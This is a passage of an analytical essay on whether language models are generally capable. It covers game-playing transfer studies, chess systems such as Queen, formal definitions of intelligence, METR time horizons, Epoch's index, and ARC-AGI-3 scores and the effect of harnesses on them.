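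A model may also lose track of the current state as its text gets longer. The million-move solution supports this, since the system gave the model the correct current position before each move. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that an interface showing models the state of the Hanoi puzzle did not delay their collapse, so supplying the position isn't always enough. Newer models are better at recalling details from long texts. When OpenAI hid eight similar passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens and asked for a particular one, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%. But recalling a passage is easier than updating a position, because the passage doesn't change.

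Most chess tests give the model the position before every move. If models err because they lose track of the state, they should therefore make few errors about the actual board and more about positions they have to imagine. This matches Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that models choose a sound first move more often than they work out a sound line to follow it. Some models make mistakes even about the board they are given. *ChessBench* (2026), which should be read with some caution because it names Claude as its author, reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Memory can't be the main problem there, because without the list the model could see the position but still had to work out which moves the rules allowed.

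Finally, language models may seem uneven partly because people judge them by human standards. People find long multiplication hard and recognising a face easy, while the reverse was long true for computers. A calculator isn't called jagged, since people expect it only to calculate. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London complains that most tests measure how closely a model resembles an intelligent human. His team instead tested how well models compress and predict sequences, and some newer models did worse than their predecessors. He concludes that developers are tuning their models to human-centred tests.

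This explanation predicts only that people will be surprised by how well a language model plays chess, not how well it should play. Nobody is surprised by a mathematician who plays like a strong amateur, and a rating near 2000 is better than most players ever reach. But a mathematician of that strength doesn't misread the board or try to play illegal moves, and language models would still make those errors if we judged them by a different standard.

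### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further in a December 2025 interview, saying that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people are good at dealing with the physical world and with one another, but bad at chess compared with machines. They seem general to themselves because they can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve.

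Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. A general system, in his sense, is one whose design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he counts human brains and today's large AI models as approximations of this. He pointed out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess and can play it as well as Carlsen does.

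LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, but that efficiency matters as well as what is possible in theory. A person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but would be hopelessly slow at most problems. To illustrate the brain's limits, he calculated how many ways it could classify signals from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort the signals into two classes. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) configurations, so it can represent only a tiny share of those ways.

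The calculation is correct, but it would make every physical system specialised, including any computer anyone could build. Almost all the sortings it counts also have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn them. Hassabis' criterion would make even an ordinary laptop general, since with enough memory it can compute anything computable, yet it learns nothing until someone programs it. Neither argument distinguishes a person from AlphaZero. In practice, they differ in how many of the tasks people care about they can learn, and how much experience they need for each.

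## Whether game skill transfers, and what engines and code add to a language model

Learning chess did not help AlphaZero learn shogi, but people usually carry something over from one skill to the next. Improvement on one task that results from training on another is called transfer. Near transfer occurs between closely related tasks, as when someone who has learned to drive one car can drive most others. Far transfer occurs between tasks with little in common, such as chess and algebra.

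### Chess lessons and school results

Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability. Chess may make people cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take it up and keep playing. To separate the two explanations, they combined the results of experiments in which some children had chess lessons and others didn't. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, counts 24 such experiments, with 2,788 children who learned chess and 2,433 who did not.

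The children who had lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher overall, 0.38 higher in mathematics and 0.25 higher in literacy. A gain of 0.34 would move an average pupil ahead of about 63% of pupils without lessons.

*Your move* treats this as a sign that chess skills transfer to school subjects. Sala and Gobet draw the opposite conclusion from their own figures. Nearly all the experiments compared chess with no new activity, and children may do better simply because they are excited by something new or expect it to help. An active control group, which gets a different new activity, removes this advantage. Only one of the experiments had such a group, and its effect was 0.10, enough to take an average pupil past 54% of the others.

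One experiment is weak evidence, but research on music lessons shows the same pattern with far more data. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 compared with no activity and 0.03 compared with another activity. Training in working memory (holding information in mind while using it) also produced near transfer, with a positive effect of 0.44 on other memory tasks even compared with another activity. Its effect on more distant skills was 0.05.

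Sala and Gobet explain these results with the theory that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, and none of them appears in an algebra problem.

### Language models trained on games

Experiments on language models need active controls because almost any extra training can teach a model to write longer answers, or to put the final answer where the scoring program checks for it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a study of mathematical training, describes a model that scored 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it didn't follow the required answer format. After training it scored 65%, and part of the rise came from learning the format.

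Three research teams have trained small open models on games and then tested them on other subjects. The *ChessArena* team used Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate conversations about chess and more than 21,000 analyses of positions by stronger models, keeping only analyses that chose one of Stockfish's top three moves. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for following the answer format, making a legal move and finding a top move.

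*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play at noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, on a puzzle about how far an object has turned and a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples on a grid.

| Study | Training game | Test | Before | After | Control |
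|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChessArena* | chess | logic puzzles | 25.9% | 48.0% | 28.0% (mathematics instead of chess) |
| Liu and colleagues | all three games | average of eight tests, mostly mathematics | 34.0% | 44.5% | 39.7% (imitating a larger model's games) |
| Xie and colleagues | Snake only | average of mathematics, geometry and questions about pictures of blocks | 49.1% | 62.3% | 49.4% (random moves marked as correct) |

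Chess training nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's score on logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Its scores on five other tests, covering programming, mathematics and reading, changed by less than two percentage points, and three fell. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, stayed at 25.19%, although the article lists it among the improvements.

The gain on logic puzzles also did not depend entirely on chess practice. *ChessArena* took the model that had imitated the chess analyses and gave it reinforcement learning on mathematics instead of chess. This model still scored 42.4% on the puzzles, compared with 28.0% when it received the same mathematical training without the chess analyses. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining the analyses with some kind of reinforcement learning. However, the analyses were also examples of careful step-by-step work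 by stronger models, and the experiment did not compare them with analyses of another subject.

A control experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained one copy of the model to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model, and it made more than half the gain that self-play produced. The gain also depended on the starting model. A model that already had reasoning training improved by only 1.4 points, from 60.4% to 61.8%, while Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 10.5 points.

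Their tests on unfamiliar games show how little the original model could do. At Pig, a dice game in which players decide whether to roll again or stop, it won 0.2% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on noughts and crosses alone, it won 97.6%. Versions trained on poker and negotiation won 98.8% and 98.6%. Training on noughts and crosses probably did not teach the model about dice. Alibaba's own version, which has ordinary training in following instructions, also won 97.6%. The simplest explanation is that the original model rarely gave usable answers and that any of this training corrected the problem.

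### Strategy or practice at writing out steps

*Stratagem* (2026), a study of self-play, separates what a model might learn from a game into advice that applies only to that game, such as "a king usually wins, so bet" in poker, and more general methods, such as listing the cases, calculating the payoff of each and choosing the best. In Kuhn poker, a player with the lowest card who faces a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and certainly lose two. Working through such cases is good practice for mathematics, even though the fact about the lowest card is useless there.

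Xie and colleagues have the best evidence that the gains don't come from format alone. In their control, the model still had to write out its reasoning and name a best and a worst move, but the moves marked correct were chosen at random. Its average rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 13.2 when the marking was accurate, so the model had to learn something about Snake to improve. Training it to imitate correct answers about Snake lowered its average to 47.2%.

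However, about 70% of the 13.2-point gain came from the questions about blocks. The mathematics score rose only from 47.7% to 49.4%, or to 50.6% when the team trained the model on both games. The instructions for Snake contained mathematical hints, such as comparing apples by the sum of their horizontal and vertical distances to find the nearest. Without these the average was 59.5%, so the hints account for only a small part of the gain.

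Xie and colleagues report that their model beats one trained on mathematics by 28.7 points in geometry. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model scored 45.6%. It seems more likely that the mathematics-trained model had a problem with the format of its answers than that it lost so much knowledge of geometry.

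Studies from 2026 extend these results to other models and games, but don't repeat the original experiments exactly. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks whose screens were drawn in text characters. The trained model scored 63.48% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, and beat versions trained on mathematics and on code. Those versions are active controls, so this is better evidence than a comparison with an untrained model. But Reasoning Gym includes many puzzles and games, so some of the transfer may be to tasks fairly similar to the training games.

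*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports transfer between less similar tasks. After a model with 7 billion parameters was trained only on logic puzzles, with no mathematics in this stage, the share of olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which used artificial logic problems, rewards for correct answers improved scores on other tests, but rewards given at random or only for the right format did not.

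*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that how far such training transfers "remains actively debated". The results so far suggest that models learn general habits that transfer to other tasks, such as considering cases separately and checking an answer against the conditions. There is little sign that chess strategy itself helps with anything else. Such transfer fits the common-elements theory, since chess and algebra have more in common for a language model than for a child. The model does both by writing text, while the child moves pieces in chess and does algebra on paper.

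A language model that learns to play better moves doesn't always write better reasoning, even about the same game. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*, found that a model trained on chess with reinforcement learning could write reasoning inconsistent with the move it then played. If the written reasoning doesn't lead to the move, training on chess may teach the model little about reasoning in other subjects.

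### Queen, a language model connected to a chess engine

Developers can connect a language model to a network that already plays chess well, instead of relying on the language model to learn chess from text. Bhaskar and colleagues did this with Queen, the chess model they released in October 2026. It has about 4 billion parameters and generates explanations of its moves in English.

Queen connects a Leela network with 240 million parameters, which processes the chess position, to SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model with little or no chess training. A bridge of about 470 million parameters links the two. The language model has 36 layers, and at every second layer up to the 31st, it can look up the internal numbers in a corresponding layer of Leela. It therefore has access to Leela's representation of the board for every word it writes, including the move.

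At first the language model can't interpret these numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program can check, starting with which piece is on a given square and which moves it can make. Later questions were about the board after up to eight further moves. By the end of this stage, Queen answered 96% of the hardest questions correctly. The team then trained it on about 8,600 explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote of chess positions. Queen's rating was then 1782.

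The rest of Queen's improvement came from seven rounds of a process much like AlphaZero's training. In each round, Queen suggested three moves for a position and wrote an analysis of the board after each one. Another language model combined the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. The team kept the explanation only if Stockfish rated its main line higher than Queen's first attempt, and then trained Queen to produce such explanations directly.

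After these rounds, Queen's rating was 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the Leela network's rating as 2987. At those ratings, Leela would score about 84% against Queen. Novaknown also points out that Queen's rating comes from 32 games against engines, is given without a margin of error, and uses a scale tied to other Leela networks.

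Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela from one version and the board questions from another to see what each part contributed. They tested both versions just after the training on Sol's explanations, so the right comparison is with 1782, not 2697.

| Version | Rating | Puzzles in which the first move was not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela, board described in text | 514 | 9.7% |
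| With Leela, but no board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The rating of 514 seems to be what the test gives any player who loses all 32 games. The weakest opponent in the test was rated 1978, so the test can't distinguish a poor player from a terrible one. UofTCSSLab's *C1-4B*, a small language model trained on chess reasoning, also lost every game and so has the same rating, although it solves 48.3% of the puzzles in its developers' test. Bhaskar and colleagues found that its first choice was a mistake in 61% of ordinary positions. At that rate it would make about 24 mistakes in a 40-move game, so its skill at puzzles was of little use in a full game.

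The puzzle scores are more informative than the ratings. The version that kept Leela but couldn't read it scored even lower than the version without Leela.

In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it doesn't simply repeat Leela's choice. But disagreeing with Leela does little harm in such positions, so the figure doesn't show that Queen has useful judgement of its own. Queen also didn't need Sol's knowledge of chess. The team trained another version on explanations that a program assembled from engine analysis and fixed phrases, and after three rounds that version was 151 points stronger than Queen had been at the same stage.

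### Models that search and models that write programs

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, added search to a language model without using a game engine. They trained the model on records of chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex until it could predict the legal moves, the position after each move and the likely result. In external planning, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search, relying on the model for all of these predictions. In internal planning, the model writes out the search tree as text before choosing a move. Both methods made the model stronger, and it reached grandmaster level at chess while examining far fewer positions than an engine normally does.

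In this system the model contains all the knowledge of chess, including the rules. The search program only keeps track of which positions to examine next and would work equally well for Hex. The disadvantage is that the model's mistakes about the rules, however rare, can mislead the search.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a game's rules as code. The model receives a plain-language description of the game and records of some matches. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next position and decide when the game is over. A program can run these functions on the recorded matches to find errors in the code. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the code to choose moves. For games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that estimates what the player can't see.

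The team tested the method on ten games, four of which they had invented for the test. In nine of them, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. The method gives a language model an exact simulator of the game, as AlphaZero had from the start, provided the code is right. If the code gets a rule wrong, the search will look for the best moves in a slightly different game.

A language model can also write a program that chooses every move itself. In a July 2026 test, language models wrote programs for eight games, and the programs played one another. Those written by Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning effort won 1,061 of 1,245 games. They cost an average of $1.58 each to write, which is less than it costs Gemini 3.1 Pro to play one game of chess at high effort. Once written, a program can play any number of games at almost no cost.

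GPT-5.5's programs won 764 of 1,118 games, although the model itself had played chess no better than random in April. The test identifies its games only by code numbers, so GPT-5.5 may play them better than it plays chess. Still, writing a program that plays well is a different skill from playing well, because a programmer needs to know the rules and how search works but doesn't have to keep track of a position for 40 moves.

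### The model, the tool or the whole

Someone with a pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers in a few seconds, but would need several minutes without it. A person who built the calculator would be just as fast with it and just as slow without it, but could build another if it broke, or perhaps one that also finds square roots if the problem changed.

Queen's language model relies on Leela, a chess network it didn't make and needed long training to learn to read. It can't make a similar network for Go, so researchers would have to supply one and train a new bridge between it and the language model. In Lehrach and colleagues' system, the language model writes the rules and people supply the search. A model that writes a complete game-playing program doesn't need people to supply any part of that program.

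A language model that writes a chess program may have copied the design, since chess programs are among the best-documented in the world and the model has probably seen the code of many of them in training. Its chess program is therefore weak evidence that it could write a player for an unfamiliar game. The four invented games are better evidence, because no one had written programs for them before.

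Removing Queen's parts one at a time doesn't show how much each contributed. The early version lost every game without Leela, and also without the training on board questions. Neither part is any use without the other, so removing either one makes it appear fully responsible for Queen's performance.

Comparing the whole system with its strongest part alone is more useful. A language model that passes every position to Stockfish and repeats the answer plays superhuman chess, but it adds nothing to the play, since a script of a few lines could do the same. By the ratings, adding the language model makes Queen 290 points weaker than its own Leela network alone.

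The language model adds the explanation, which Leela can't give. Queen often finds a better move than GPT-5.6 Sol but explains it less well. Bhaskar and colleagues had Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5, and for the use of chess concepts it gave Queen's 2.76 and its own 3.61. Sol may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that Queen's explanations are a weakness, because an idea that Queen invents in one round can become training material for the next.

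In Lehrach and colleagues' system, the same comparison favours the language model. Tree search can't play a game without its rules, and for the four invented games, the language model wrote the only rules code that the search used.

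## How to measure general capability

A chess engine has one ability and a language model has many, so comparing them requires a way to combine scores on different tasks. For example, a test might cover ten abilities, including chess, and score each out of 100.

| System | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | one 100, nine 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | nine 80, one 20 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
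| Even performer | ten 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

The language model and the even performer have the same average, but anyone who needs the model's weak ability would find them very different. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, penalises unevenness, but it can be too sensitive to one low score. If the language model scored 0 on its weak ability, its geometric mean would be 0, the same as the engine's, and scoring 1 instead would raise it to 52. Using only the lowest score ignores the other nine.

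Each of these summaries depends on a judgement about how far strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. The choice of which abilities to list can also change the result. If the designers split chess into openings, tactics and endgames, three of the engine's twelve scores would be 100, and its average would rise from 10 to 25.

### Two theoretical definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a list by including every task a computer could simulate. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of an agent π as

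Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Each μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Environments with simple patterns therefore count most, and the patternless problems in LeCun's argument about the brain hardly count.

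AlphaZero's chess skill would contribute almost nothing to its score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, even perfect play would add only 2^−1000 to the score. A language model would presumably score higher because it can attempt many simple environments described in text, such as a row of buttons where only one gives a reward.

Nobody can calculate how much higher, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can make the same agent look almost as intelligent as possible or hardly intelligent.

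François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had a different objection. A developer can buy skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed to measure skill-acquisition efficiency instead. Without its weights for different tasks and courses of training, his formula averages the following quantity over a chosen set of tasks:

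generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system could not have derived from the best solution to its training examples. Priors are the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that learned from less experience gets the higher score.

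AlphaZero scores badly on Chollet's measure even at chess, because it needed 44 million training games. Language models are harder to score. They can pick up a new task from a few examples, but they were trained on much of the internet, which also counts as experience. No one knows how much of that text is relevant to a given task, and Chollet's exact definitions use the same uncomputable program lengths as Legg and Hutter's.

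### Levels and profiles

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The paper uses the performance scale described earlier, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and also separates narrow systems from general ones. It classifies AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging general AI.

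A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. If the scores in the table above were percentiles among skilled adults, the language model would be rated competent, because it is above the median in nine of the ten abilities. Its rating would be the same whether it scored 20 or 0 in the remaining ability.

The grid doesn't specify which tasks to test, so it isn't enough to place the models of November 2026. They are far above the competent level in mathematics, and a chess rating near 2000 probably counts as competent too. Whether they are competent at most cognitive tasks depends on which other tasks are included.

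*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures general capability by scoring ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from correlations between people's scores on different tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and full marks require matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from one session to the next.

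GPT-5's total score of 57 makes it seem more than halfway to the level of a well-educated adult, but the geometric mean of the same ten scores is 0. AlphaZero would score nothing, because it can't read the questions and chess isn't one of the ten abilities. Each score is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model couldn't score higher there even if it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

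A deeper objection to the choice of abilities is that psychologists grouped them by how scores vary among people, and scores may vary differently among machines. For instance, a person who knows a great deal must have a working long-term memory, but GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge without being able to store anything new.

### Time horizons and Epoch's index

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues had skilled people complete tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve that can be written as

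P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 0.9, a model would complete 22% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 13 minutes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can be trusted with an hour's work. The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, and later models have much longer ones.

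The main objection to time horizons is that they depend on the kind of task. METR found in 2025 that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. AlphaZero has no time horizon on METR's tasks because it can't attempt them. On a test of only chess games, the time a human needs would barely help predict whether AlphaZero wins, since it can beat a grandmaster whether the game takes three minutes or six hours.

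Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It works somewhat like an Elo rating in which the models' opponents are benchmarks. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark k has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, ten more points of capability would raise that to 73%. Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores it has, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

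Epoch AI's index assumes that one quantity explains performance on every benchmark. It gives GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, a value of 158.6, with an interval from 156.4 to 165.9, well above GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-4o at 129.3. But GPT-5.5's chess at high effort was indistinguishable from random moves. A single number for general capability can be accurate on average without revealing a weakness of that size. The index also can't score AlphaZero, because none of the benchmarks can be run on it.

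### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet wanted a test that practice couldn't help with, and published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles alongside his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed outline with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, for example that objects persist and shapes have an inside and an outside. Chollet limited what a solver has to know and showed only a few examples to try to keep the denominator of his formula roughly constant.

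People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition based on them, two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, was solved by at least two untrained people.

Computers took longer to solve the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. The paper is by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. Language models that answered without reasoning did poorly regardless of size, and the first real progress by language models came with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

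The foundation suspects that some of this reflects contamination rather than progress in general reasoning. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test or something very similar. While working on one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. Those are the puzzles' standard colour codes, but the instructions had mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test.

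This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, but not that it had seen the private puzzles. It could have done well on those without seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these, the model would find few of the private puzzles unfamiliar.

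Small specialised programs can also do well on the puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. It is less than a third the size of Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. A test designed to measure general intelligence can become another narrow task when people build systems for it.

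### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. No one explains the controls, the rules or the goal, and a language model is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

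In one of the first games, the player has to carry a symbol across a map to a matching object, changing the symbol on the way until it fits. New players have to discover all of this by pressing keys. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters or numbers, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing games. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for the competition.

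The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the player uses, because a player can complete levels through extensive trial and error. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winning program in a trial version completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. The program mostly learned which actions changed the screen and tried many of those.

For a level that people typically complete in h actions and the AI completes in a, the score is

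S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. The test stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. A player who completes only the first three can't score above 6/15, or 40%.

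These weights keep lucky early successes from counting for much. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. Opus never worked out the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes and was needed for the second level. GPT-5.5 and Opus also both kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

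### The human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline h for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

When the test came out, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100% and the score of the leading AI models at 0.26%. The 100% means that some people could solve every game, not that a typical person could. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human figure, but the average is certainly below 100%, since the baseline for each level excludes people who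 gave up on it.

People and models also had different incentives to be careful in this comparison. Testers received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, so they had a financial incentive to work quickly and no penalty for extra key presses. A model can write pages of reasoning before each action, and none of it counts toward the score. A person who knew that only actions counted would probably have played more slowly and used fewer actions.

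### Scores from March to November 2026

The foundation changed the scoring rule after the launch, and its April paper reports a score of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time. If all 55 games had five levels, that score would be equivalent to completing the first level of about four games at human speed and nothing else.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
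|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are all from the semi-private games. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

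The scores near 100% seem to come from the harness that keeps the model's reasoning. Faisal confirms this for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% without naming the harness. Neither score can have come from the standard harness, because Faisal reports that the highest score there is 81.2%, by Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These results are for Astra at maximum effort, in the harness that keeps its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

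Astra took notes on each game's rules and objects in its own shorthand. One note listed which parts of a mechanism to extend or shorten, in what order and by how much. Astra's method resembles the code world models of Lehrach and colleagues, except that Astra had to discover the rules, while their model received a description of them.

Astra was not efficient in every sense. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula also accounts for what a system already knew, which action counts leave out. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games during training, it would need few actions in a new one, and the score would overstate how efficiently it learns. Nothing published shows that OpenAI trained it this way, but outsiders can't rule it out. Systems built for the games can do well.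 The winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56%, more than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness, though on a different set of games.

### How much the harness matters

GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose private reasoning the original harness deleted after every action. Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 40 screens at most, and some levels take more than 40 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

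The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the interface ARC Prize used put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage compared with Claude. According to the article, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use the same setup for every company so that the comparison is fair. Since September the foundation has also reported scores from other setups, labelled separately.

Both harnesses are reasonable tests. The standard one tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to work under that constraint. The other keeps the model's reasoning between actions, which is closer to how customers use these models and to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next.

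The harness can affect a score more than the model's reasoning effort does. Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none" when it could keep its reasoning, but 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it did better at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated claim that Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses, and The Next Web admits it made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement for two months.

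A harness can also contain human knowledge about the task. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 using three of the public games. It raised Opus' score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores with such harnesses measure their designers' ingenuity as well as the model's. Keeping a model's reasoning is different because it adds no information about the games.

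### Why ARC Prize doesn't call the result AGI

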